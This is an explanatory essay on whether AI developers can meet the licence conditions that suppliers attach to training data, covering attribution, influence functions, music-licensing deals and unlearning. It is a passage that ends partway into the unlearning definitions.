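# Can a trained AI model honor obligations attached to its training sources?

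## What conditions sources carry, and what training does to the sources

Developers train AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, on large collections of text, images, music and records from the open web, publishers, public bodies and archives. Some of these suppliers attach conditions to the use of their material. A photographer may want credit, a publisher of medical guidelines may forbid anyone to reword its recommendations, and an Indigenous community may want its elders to decide who hears a ceremonial song. A *source* is a body of training material from one supplier, such as an archive, a publisher's catalogue or a dataset. A *condition* is a duty the supplier attaches to using the source, by licence, contract, law or community rule.

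Most conditions are written for someone who holds a copy of the source. If a hospital posts a guideline on its website, the publisher can find and recognize it, check the credit line and ask the hospital to take it down. Training blends every source into one set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which determine its answers, so the model holds no separate copy of that sort. Can a developer still meet a supplier's conditions after training, and can the supplier tell whether the developer has?

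Researchers and lawyers have proposed seven ways to honor the obligations attached to training sources. A developer could trace answers back to their sources, remove a source after training, label the sources during training, or give each source its own part of the model. The developer could also keep the source outside the model and look it up when needed, check queries and answers while the model is in use, or accept binding duties under contract and law.

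### Four kinds of condition

The most familiar kind of condition is a restriction, which rules out certain uses, typically commercial ones. Local Contexts (2023), a nonprofit that works with Indigenous communities, offers 20 Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels for cultural material and 10 Biocultural Labels for biological collections and data. Communities adapt the wording and attach the labels, as digital tags, to recordings, datasets, museum items and genetic samples. With the template wording of Local Contexts' *TK Non-Commercial (TK NC)*, a community permits research, study and public presentation but asks users not to turn the material into something for sale. Other restrictions depend on the person or the date. Local Contexts' *TK Labels* describes labels for material with seasonal conditions of use, where a chatbot's operator could check the date, and for material with gender restrictions,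 where the operator would have to rely on what users say about themselves.

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that the tribes of New Zealand's far north set up more than 30 years ago, has written restrictions aimed at AI. It builds Māori speech and language tools and licenses them under a *Kaitiakitanga* licence, from the Māori word for guardianship. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that the licence for its Papa Reo programming interface prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else at odds with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a legally binding agreement before getting access. The guardianship in Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* extends to "the models derived from the data", so Te Hiku regards its interest as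 continuing after training begins. A sister licence, Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, treats any attempt to build Māori datasets or language models with the tool as a direct violation.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service in England. Its open licence lets anyone in the UK reuse most of this content free of charge, even commercially. The licence excludes all AI use, which requires written permission and a signed agreement.

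Some suppliers can withdraw their material on notice, sometimes years after handing it over. NICE's draft template of August 2017, for firms that carry its guidelines on their own sites, lets NICE end access on 30 days' written notice, or at once if the firm breaks the terms. The firm must also refresh its stored copies whenever NICE asks. A 2014 trial licence from NICE required the user to remove all NICE content from its servers at the end date. NICE sets these terms because it revises and withdraws guidance, and an old dose recommendation can hurt someone. Some suppliers care about retention itself. *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy and IP Agreement Template*, from Far North District Council in New Zealand, bars outsiders from keeping or using Māori data without prior written consent. It is far from clear whether a developer who deletes the files but keeps the trained model has stopped keeping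 the data.

Positive duties require the user to do something, and the most common is to give credit. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known standard copyright licences, includes an attribution clause in all six of them. Its *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains that the user must give "appropriate credit", link to the licence and indicate any changes, in any reasonable manner that does not suggest the licensor's endorsement. Communities use the TK Attribution label, whose text appears in Local Contexts' *Labels*, to correct records that left out or misnamed the people a work came from, and to ask every later user to use the correct name. NICE's clause is the broadest, requiring credit even where the content is "not visible but used to underpin a product", which fairly describes a guideline inside a trained model.

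The other positive duty is *faithful representation*, which requires a model's statements about a source, or on its authority, to match the source. NICE applies this duty strictly and requires users to reproduce individual recommendations as published, without amending their wording or structure. Language models tend to paraphrase, so a developer could break this rule with an answer that any doctor would call accurate. The TK Verified label from Local Contexts is less strict. A community applies it when it is satisfied with how others present its material.

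Procedural duties require someone to take a particular step in a process. The important one for AI is a *human review condition*, which requires a person to approve answers to a stated class of queries before users see them. Medical publishers have obvious reasons to want this condition, but no published licence seems to contain it. The closest example comes from NICE, which offers to have its experts check a product's use of NICE content for accuracy and context. A draft international licence from NICE (2018) makes use of the content subject to an agreed level of that service. But the experts check the product once and never see the individual answers. NICE's application page for AI use mentions an approval process, a signed licence and a fee for international users, but not the review of answers.

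Other provisions for human involvement are weaker. The New Zealand government's *Māori Data and AI*, on data.govt.nz, advises businesses to keep a person in the process and to check with Māori that an AI system is interpreting their data in the right context, but this advice isn't binding. Communities that apply Local Contexts' permission labels expect anyone planning an unlisted use to approach the cultural authorities directly, so a person does make a decision, but about the use rather than about an individual answer.

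These conditions vary in legal force. Te Hiku's interface licence depends on a signature. Kukutai notes that TK Labels are not legally enforceable. They help institutions that already want to behave well. Creative Commons licences fall in between, because they bind only where copyright applies. Creative Commons accepts that much AI use falls outside copyright in many jurisdictions and that its licence conditions "were not designed for the AI context". It is developing a separate framework, CC signals, for AI use.

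The person with the legal right to set conditions may also be the wrong person to set them. In March 1890 an amateur anthropologist, Jesse Walter Fewkes, recorded members of the Passamaquoddy Tribe of Maine on wax cylinders. In *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data*, Anderson, Hudson and colleagues (2026) point out that the rights went first to Fewkes and then to Harvard University, and the people who sang and spoke had none. The tribe now attaches its own TK Labels to the recordings at the Library of Congress. Since copyright holders apply Creative Commons licences and communities apply labels, one item can carry both, and the two can appear to conflict. For example, an open licence may permit any use with credit while a label reserves the material for community use. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues recommend dialogue in such cases. That is sensible for a museum with one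 collection, but it is hard to picture a developer doing it for millions of sources.

### A hypothetical archive

Suppose a rural community keeps an archive of 2,000 documents on herbal medicine: interviews with healers, descriptions of plants, and remedies copied from old notebooks. The community lets a developer train a model on them under three conditions. When the model draws on the archive, it must represent the material faithfully and credit the archive. A named person at the archive must approve the answer to any question about doses before the user sees it. The developer must withdraw the documents if the archive gives notice. One document describes a willow-bark tea for aching joints and warns readers never to give it to children.

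The first and last of these conditions closely resemble some of NICE's terms. The review condition goes further than anything in NICE's terms, but a careful archive might well require it.

### What training does to a source

Some conditions get lost before training starts. A developer who copies text from the public web may know only a page's address, and Creative Commons observes that one page can hold an article by one author, comments by another and pictures from a third supplier. A TK Label usually sits in a catalogue record beside the recording or transcript, so a program that copies only the transcript loses the condition. Better record-keeping can fix this part of the problem. The engineering association IEEE (2025) has published a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data, and a developer can keep such records for every file it collects.

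Training itself is harder to get around. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Say the text runs "willow-bark tea eases joint" and the next word is "pain". If the model gave "pain" a probability of 10 percent, it did badly. The program scores the miss with a *loss*, the negative logarithm of that probability, which here comes to about 2.3; at 90 percent the loss would have been about 0.1. Next the program computes the *gradient*, which records for each weight how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

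new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The program averages the gradient over a large batch of text before each update to the weights. It repeats this until the model has processed trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on tasks with graded answers, which changes the same weights again.

The formula has no term for the supplier. In a standard model, nearly every weight is used in nearly every prediction, so the willow-bark document shifts billions of weights by minute amounts, and a car manual in the same batch shifts the same ones. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, but they ordinarily select them by the token and its context, not by who supplied the text. The archive is also a tiny part of the training data. If its documents average 1,000 words, they total roughly 2.7 million tokens, or about one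 token in four million in a training run of ten trillion.

A developer might log how far each document moved each weight, then use the log to calculate the archive's share or subtract it. Even if such a log were practical, the movements it recorded would depend on the order of the documents, because each training step starts from weights that all the earlier documents have already moved. In a toy model with a single weight *w*, let the probability of the word "pain" be *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), with *w* starting at 0 and *p* therefore at 0.5. With a step size of 1, each document that contains the sentence raises *w* by 1 − *p*. The archive's document comes first and raises *w* by 0.50, which brings *p* to 0.62. An encyclopedia page with the same sentence comes next and therefore raises *w* by only 0.38, to 0.88.

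If the order is swapped, the weight still ends at 0.88, but the log records 0.50 for the encyclopedia and 0.38 for the archive, so the archive's share depends on the order of the files. Subtracting that share also fails to recover the model that would have existed without the archive. In the original order, subtracting the archive's 0.50 leaves a weight of 0.38, but training on the encyclopedia page alone would give 0.50. Both problems arise even with one weight and two documents. Some critics go further and argue that it is a mistake to add all the contributions into shared weights at all.

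Models can still reproduce some passages from their training documents word for word, especially passages that recurred often. But even a memorized passage is not stored separately in the model, and much of what a model learns from the archive will be things it also learned elsewhere. Creative Commons doubts that developers can credit single training items, for both reasons: the effect of one item on one output is difficult to isolate in a very large training set, and the same information appears in many places. It does think that developers can credit a whole dataset or list the web domains they used. But a list of several million domains would give little credit to a community that wants its name beside its own remedy.

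### Trigger, action and proof

To enforce a condition, a developer needs a *trigger*, which is a test of whether the condition applies to a given query or answer. The developer also needs an action that fulfills the condition, and proof of that action that the supplier, or someone the supplier trusts, can check.

NICE's 2017 template has all of these, and they are almost trivially easy to supply. The firm's software fetches a particular guideline, so there is no doubt about when the terms apply. The action is to print a credit line and disclaimer, whose form and placement NICE must accept before the service goes live. For proof, the firm sends monthly usage reports and gives NICE's officers access to the product, and NICE may put a tracking pixel, a tiny image that registers each page view, inside the content. A tracking pixel does not survive training. For the herbal archive the same requirements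 look like this:

| Condition | Trigger | Action | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful representation, with credit | The answer draws on the archive | Name the archive and keep to the content of its documents | A record of which answers drew on the archive, and a comparison with the documents |
| Review of dose questions | The query asks about a dose | Hold the answer until the named person approves it | A log of approvals, with evidence that no dose answer bypassed it |
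| Withdrawal on notice | The archive's notice arrives | Take the archive's influence out of the model | Evidence that the model now resembles one that never trained on the archive |

Each condition is difficult to honor for a different reason. A withdrawal request arrives as a letter, so it is easy to recognize, but carrying it out and proving that it was done are hard. To give credit, the developer only has to add a name to the answer, but must first know that the archive shaped it, which is hard to determine from the weights. Faithfulness adds a complication because the model may have blended the archive's willow-bark remedy with a hundred web pages that omit the warning about children. If it then recommends the tea for a child and credits the archive, the credit makes things worse by attributing the advice to a source that warned about children.

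A developer can often recognize a dose question from the query alone, without knowing anything about sources, but how easy the condition is to honor depends on how it is drafted. If it covers every dose question about herbal medicine, the trigger is simple, but one person in a rural archive has to handle a large share of the world's questions about herbal doses. If it covers only answers that rest on the archive's documents, her workload becomes manageable, but the developer has to determine which answers those are.

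## Tracing an answer back to the sources that shaped it

*Data attribution* means estimating how much each training item contributed to a given output. If a developer could do this reliably for every answer, it could meet most of the herbal archive's conditions through routine record-keeping. It could print the archive's name under the answers that drew on it, pay the archive a share of the income from them, and hold back a dose answer only when the archive's documents had shaped it. The archive's reviewer would then have a manageable number of answers to approve, instead of the answers to a large share of the world's questions about herbal doses.

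*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) gives wider reasons for tracing answers to their sources. A licence fee may satisfy people who write for money, but those who write to become known as experts need readers to see their names. Attribution also matters to users, because they take the blame if a chatbot puts another writer's distinctive idea into their work, and they currently have no way to notice. Wührl and colleagues also expect creators who get neither credit nor money to contribute less of the new material that future models need.

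"Attribution" can refer to several tests. A developer may credit a document because the answer resembles it, because training on it changed the answer, or because it was in the training data. Wührl and colleagues distinguish these tests because they can give different results. For example, if an encyclopedia page repeats the archive's sentence about willow bark, the page and the archive resemble the answer equally, whichever one the model learned from. A condition that applies when an answer "draws on" the archive seems to concern causes, as does most of the mathematics of attribution.

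### The influence function

The obvious way to test whether a document shaped an answer is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes. This change is the *leave-one-out effect*. Measuring it takes a whole training run per document, which is too expensive for a large model. An *influence function* is a formula that estimates the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula as follows.

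Write θ for the model's weights, taken together as one long list of numbers, and z₁ to zₙ for the *n* training items. L(θ, z) is the loss on item z. Training looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss as small as possible. Now add an adjustable extra dose, ε, of one item z, so that training minimizes

(1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, z)

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's own share of the average, which amounts to dropping z. Call the best weights for a given dose θ(ε). At a minimum the gradient, written ∇, is zero:

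(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ(ε), zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The Hessian records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. One document can shift the weights much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrain the weights less there.

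Dropping z takes ε from 0 to −1/n, so the weights move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z). The last step is to see what this does to the query z′, meaning the user's question together with the model's answer. Its loss changes by its own gradient times the movement of the weights:

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

The raised T means to multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. If the total is positive, dropping z would make the answer less likely, so z supported it. If the total is negative, z made the answer less likely.

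For example, a model with a single weight θ might be trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each number x. The best θ is then the mean, 5. At that point the gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1. If the output of interest is θ itself, its gradient is also 1. The formula predicts that dropping 9 will change θ by ⅓ × 1 × 1 × (−4) ≈ −1.33. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

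The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all three data points, including the one being removed. Removing *x* from a set of *n* numbers changes the mean by (θ* − x)/(n − 1), but the formula gives (θ* − x)/n. With three numbers, the formula gives two-thirds of the true change, and with a thousand it gives 99.9 percent. One document among billions contributes almost nothing to the total curvature, so the formula ought to be very accurate for language models.

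The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. As Sindlinger and colleagues note, developers rarely train language models to that point, and the loss often has directions that are flat or curve downward. Researchers can modify the Hessian so that it has an inverse, but the formula then estimates a somewhat different quantity. The leave-one-out effect is also hard to estimate reliably because it depends heavily on chance events in training, such as the order of the data.

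### Making the formula fit a language model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a small model with 100 million weights, it has ten quadrillion entries, far too many to store or invert. The main methods differ in how they get around this problem.

EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied to large language models in 2023, breaks the Hessian into smaller tables by treating each layer of the model separately. Within a layer, the gradient is the product of the incoming signal and the error signal coming back, and EK-FAC assumes that the two vary independently. This lets it split the layer's part of the Hessian into two small tables. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full part would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 16 million each. EK-FAC then makes another pass over the data to correct their scale. Without that correction,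 the method is called K-FAC.

TrackStar, from Tyler Chang and colleagues (2025), compresses the gradients instead. A random projection turns each document's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, called a sketch, while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the sketches and gives less weight to directions that dominate the queries in general. It also scales all sketches to the same length, so that a document with a huge gradient doesn't rank first for every query. A developer only has to compute the training sketches once and can then compare them with every new query.

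Both of these methods work from the finished model, whereas unrolling methods follow the training run. They start with the change a document made to the weights at its training step, track that change through every later step, and calculate how much of it remains at the end. Each later step multiplies the change by (I − step size × H), where I is the identity matrix, which would leave the change as it is, and H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss at that step.

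Unrolling works well on the toy model, in which the archive raised the single weight by 0.50 and the encyclopedia then raised it by 0.38, to 0.88. The curvature at the encyclopedia's step is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, so the archive's unrolled contribution is 0.50 × (1 − 0.24), or 0.38. This estimate is right to two decimals, because training on the encyclopedia alone gives a weight of 0.50, which is 0.38 less than 0.88. The encyclopedia's contribution stays at 0.38 because it came last. Both documents therefore get the same score, and swapping their order doesn't change the scores.

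Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing unrolling methods assumed plain gradient descent, while developers almost always use AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's steps using running averages of past gradients. They built a version that follows AdamW and compared its scores with the results of leaving items out of training. At the smallest step size they tried on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. On Llama 3.2-1B it rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but it reached only 0.28 at the largest step size. Errors grow with the size of the steps and with the number of steps left to run.

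MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, differentiates the query's loss through the whole training run. It is accurate but hard to scale to many queries. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.833 for MAGIC on GPT-2 and 0.845 for the AdamW method. Both correlations are high, but the training run in that test had only 16 steps, using 512 short passages in batches of 32. A full training run has hundreds of thousands of steps, and Deng and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy would be much lower over a run that long.

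### Matching the wording instead

A developer can also look for text that the answer shares with the training data, without computing influence scores. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI built for its open OLMo models, searches the training data for passages that appear word for word in the model's answer and shows the user where they came from. Anyone can check a match by reading the two texts side by side, but an influence score can't be checked this way.

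But a match shows only shared wording, and Wührl and colleagues stress that similarity isn't evidence that the model relied on the document. They know of only one tool that displays matching training text alongside a model's output, and it handles only verbatim matches. Such a search finds nothing if the model rephrases the willow-bark remedy, and it may return the archive, the encyclopedia and forty health blogs if the model repeats a common sentence.

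BM25, a standard keyword search, is a looser kind of text matching. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for a model that had never trained on the archive. Researchers include it in their tests as a low-compute baseline that an influence method should beat.

### Do the scores find the right documents?

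Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most direct test, in November 2026. They picked a property of text, either a grammatical construction or a fact that links two names, and removed the sentences that contained it. Then they trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another on the remaining text, with between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered in these cases, so a good attribution method should find them.

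The filtering worked well for most of the grammar. The largest model scored 86 percent on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative sentence, but only 54 percent without the relevant training sentences, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers then ranked about five million training sentences by influence and checked the top ten for each query. For constructions like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten had the relevant property. For reflexives such as "himself", the best influence method scored 30 percent, while BM25 scored 100 percent. For facts, influence methods reached at most 35 percent in one body of text and 26 percent in Wikipedia.

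For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influential sentences are relevant on average, which seems fair, since a model probably learns something about Paris from every sentence that mentions it. But nobody would cite a dateline as the source for a capital city, because it doesn't state that the city is a capital.

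The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported well. A model trained without any sentence in which the researchers detected both names in a fact still got about 400 of those right, whether from related facts, sentences the researchers missed, or guessing a likely answer. For these facts, there may be no document whose removal would change the answer, and this problem is especially serious when several sources contain the same information.

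These were small models, and each result came from one training run. The task is not obviously easier with larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Laura Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and found documents that supported the fact in question among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. They also cite Chang and colleagues' own finding that BM25 beat TrackStar at retrieving documents that state the fact.

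Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why a keyword search can beat a method that uses the model's own gradients by changing one feature of the training data at a time. They taught a 4-billion-weight model invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients, found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10 percent when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent under the same change. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25, the keyword search, did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names of the invented functions.

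Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. First, only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their signal. Second, the usual loss weakens that signal further, because its gradient for a token contains the factor (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives the token. If *p* is 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, so the documents a model learned a fact from become harder to trace as it learns the fact better.

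As a simple remedy, Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one that lacks this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Averaged over their tests, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one setting, a basic gradient method improved from 1 percent to 100 percent. On an existing benchmark of ordinary facts, they removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 46 percent with the changes, compared with 30 percent without them. This is progress, and some of the low numbers above may reflect a fixable flaw. Still, all the answers in the invented tests were one token long, and Yu and colleagues urge caution in real-world use.

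Keyword search also has trouble with literary texts, which matters to novelists and poets. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to make a generated sentence more likely and another to make it less likely. They then ranked training passages by how differently the two copies predicted them. To test a ranking, they trained the original model for one step on the top 20 passages and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. On Wikipedia text, their method had only a modest advantage over BM25 keyword search, with changes of 77 and 68 percent. On literary texts, where style matters more than names and dates, the probability changed by 471 percent with their method and 104 percent with BM25. Random passages changed it by 43 percent.

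A method can find influential documents without accurately measuring how much each one counts. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC influence scores to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted those examples or doubled their weight and retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes ran opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the same examples to teach the desired behavior worked much better than rewriting random ones. The scores had therefore identified examples that mattered, but they poorly predicted the effect of removing them. A payment scheme that treats each score as the amount a source contributed would rely on those poor predictions.

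### Using a trace while the model answers

To trigger an obligation, attribution has to work for each answer, before or soon after the user sees it. The amount of computation this takes depends heavily on the method. Liu and colleagues ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four high-end chips, and their software was on average 3.2 times as fast as the best alternative. But they scored only 512 passages, about 260,000 tokens, in each timing run. A training run of ten trillion tokens is nearly 40 million times larger.

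An index of sketches would spread much of that computation over many queries. Suppose a developer cuts ten trillion tokens into passages of 512 and stores a sketch of 10,000 two-byte numbers for each. The index would hold about 20 billion sketches and take up about 400 terabytes. Building it would take roughly as much computation as another training run, because the developer has to compute a gradient for every passage. Each new version of the model would also need a new index. A large company could pay for this if it had to. The reverse method of Berdoz and colleagues looks hopeless at that scale because it requires passing the entire training set through two models for every answer.

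Suppliers face a different obstacle, because ranking an archive against everything else in the training data requires access to that data. Wührl and colleagues point out that commercial services do not even disclose what their training data contains. The herbal archive could not run the calculation itself, and would have to trust the developer's number unless the contract let an independent auditor repeat the work.

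Even an auditor with full access would have to choose a method, and the result would depend largely on that choice. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Some used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same type, while chance would give 50 percent. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A licence with terms "in proportion to influence" but no named method gives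 both parties an opportunity to do this.

The most serious difficulty is that a document can influence an answer without being the source of its claim. Suppose the model recommends the willow-bark tea for a child's aching joints, against the archive's warning. The archive's document probably made the words about joints more likely and the words about children less likely. A single score for the whole answer adds the two effects together and could easily be positive, which would credit the archive with advice it warned against. Scores for individual tokens would help, but someone would still have to compare the answer with the document to check that it represents the document faithfully, because influence scores don't make that comparison.

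Missed documents cause the most trouble for the review condition. If a fact-supporting document appears in the top 500 only about half the time, a trigger based on that list will let many dose answers through unreviewed. A developer could lower the threshold until the trigger catches almost all of them, but then nearly every herbal question would go to the reviewer, and the trace would save her little work.

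### Crediting and paying whole sources

Defenders of attribution can answer much of this by pointing out that suppliers seldom need a trace to a single document. The archive wants credit for its collection as a whole. A developer could measure the combined effect of all 2,000 documents, which is more likely to be detectable than the effect of any one of them. The developer can't simply add up the individual scores, because documents interact, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that leave-one-out scores tend to miss such group effects.

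Economists have a standard way to divide a joint result, the *Shapley value*. It is the average improvement a source brings when it joins the training data, taken over every order in which the sources could join. In the toy model, the archive adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.38 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.44. The encyclopedia also gets 0.44, and the shares add up to the full 0.88. Wührl and colleagues discuss a proposal to pay creators this way. But the method requires retraining on different combinations of sources. Three sources have eight combinations, and 20 have more than a million, so in practice anyone using the method has to sample or approximate.

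In the simplest arrangement, the developer publishes a list of the sources in the training data and pays each a fee, whether or not it influenced a particular answer. Wührl and colleagues consider this the easiest form of attribution if everyone cooperates, and for a hypothetical writing assistant they combine it with a more selective method. Authors would share a licence fee for training, and the software would show an alert, with the author's name and a small payment, only when it suggested something close to a rare creative element in their work. Common plot lines and stock metaphors would not trigger an alert. If several works matched, the oldest would come first, so that nobody could earn credit by flooding the web with copies.

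Such rules against gaming would also matter for influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the verbless fragments ranked so high because scaling all gradients to the same length favors very short texts. If they are right, a supplier paid by that score could earn more by splitting its archive into thousands of fragments as short as datelines.

Errors matter less when dividing money than when assigning credit. If the mistakes are random, a supplier who is underpaid for one answer will be overpaid for another, and over millions of answers the total payment may be about right. Systematic mistakes do not cancel out, and Sindlinger and colleagues list unfair compensation among the main risks of putting influence scores to practical use.

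One of the clearest payment deals so far comes from ProRata, a company that runs an AI answer service. It advertises a 50 percent revenue share for its content partners and has signed an agreement with an organization that represents 99 percent of Danish news organizations. Wührl and colleagues describe the deal as a sign that well-organized creators can get better terms. But ProRata attributes answers to articles it looks up when a user asks a question, so it doesn't need to trace them through the model's weights.

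### Music licences that require attribution

Music rights holders have gone furthest in writing attribution into contracts. In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish performing rights society, announced a licence for AI companies (Desmarais, Euronews, 2025). The first company to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers generate songs. The licence requires third-party attribution technology, with Sureel as the preferred provider, according to *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* by CISAC, the international confederation of performing rights societies. CISAC writes that this "makes revenues auditable in real time".

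Interspace Music's *IMPEL and Sureel AI Launch AI Attribution Sandbox* (2026) reports that in July 2026 IMPEL and a partner organization began a project in which independent music publishers can test whether Sureel's tools help to divide value fairly. That question was still open, so testing it is sensible, though ideally the test would come before a licence requires the technology.

STIM describes attribution more cautiously than the launch announcement does, calling it "a relatively new and untested method". Songfox pays once for training, and STIM divides that sum equally among all the works in the licence. Songfox also pays for the songs that users generate, and STIM intends to divide this money according to the attribution results. If those results prove unreliable, STIM bases the division on how the service used the works in training. Licensees initially send in their analyses every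 month, partly so that STIM can evaluate the technology. RouteNote, a music distributor, described the first phase as a pilot with "only a limited number of works".

The provider's independence has also become less clear. In June 2026 Warner Music Group announced an agreement to acquire Sureel, whose technology, according to Warner, breaks each work into component parts and traces how AI models use them. That description could fit a measure of similarity as easily as a measure of influence. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) reports that Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform. But Warner, one of the largest owners of recordings and songs, is acquiring a company whose results help decide how much Warner's competitors earn. Because the choice of method can change a ranking so much, other rights holders have good reason to ask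 for an outside check.

ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that Canada's SOCAN, which represents more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, will list a different company, Musical AI, as an approved attribution partner. Creators who opt in are to receive credit and payment when their work measurably influences a generated track.

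These agreements show that rights societies can demand attribution and that at least some AI companies will accept it, but they don't yet show that the attributions are correct. STIM's fallback is sensible because a society can always divide a pool of money by some other rule when a trace fails. The herbal archive has no such fallback for its dose answers, because a missed trace means a patient reads an answer that nobody approved.

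## Removing a source after training

If the archive can't find out which answers drew on its documents, it may still be able to have the documents' influence removed from the model. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain data. A supplier who can withdraw its data also has leverage over every other condition. Suppose the model keeps recommending the willow-bark tea for children in the archive's name, or the developer lets dose answers through without approval. The archive can't correct the model, but if it can send a letter that makes the developer remove all 2,000 documents, the developer has a reason to honor the other conditions before any letter arrives. Because the letter triggers the removal, nobody has to work out which sources each answer drew on.

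How much leverage a removal clause gives depends on what the developer stands to lose. A model would hardly change if it lost one token in four million, but a music service would notice if most of a country's songwriters left. Leverage also depends on the cost of removal. If removing a source means repeating the whole training run, even a tiny archive can threaten the developer with an enormous expense, so few developers would sign the clause. Cheaper removal would make the clause acceptable but reduce the threat.

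### Exact and approximate unlearning

The standard definition compares the altered model with the one the developer would have obtained without the source. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, state it as follows. Let D be the training data, F the part that the developer must forget, and R the rest. Θ_R is the model that comes from training on R alone. Θ′ is the model that comes from training on all of D and then unlearning F. Because training involves chance, each of these is a random quantity with many possible outcomes. Unlearning is *exact* if the two have the same probability distribution:

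distribution of Θ′ = distribution of Θ_R

Training the one-weight toy model involves no randomness, so exact unlearning of the archive must produce 0.50, the weight that results from training on the encyclopedia alone. Subtracting the archive's logged share gives a different weight, so it is not exact unlearning.

Whether a source has been removed exactly depends on the removal procedure and can't be determined from the finished weights alone. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that models trained on different data can end up with the same weights, and that training twice on the same data can produce different weights. An archive that wants proof of exact removal therefore needs a trustworthy record of how the developer produced the new model.

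*Approximate* unlearning tolerates a small gap between the two distributions. The most common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a published result reveals about any one person. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires that for every set S of possible models

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

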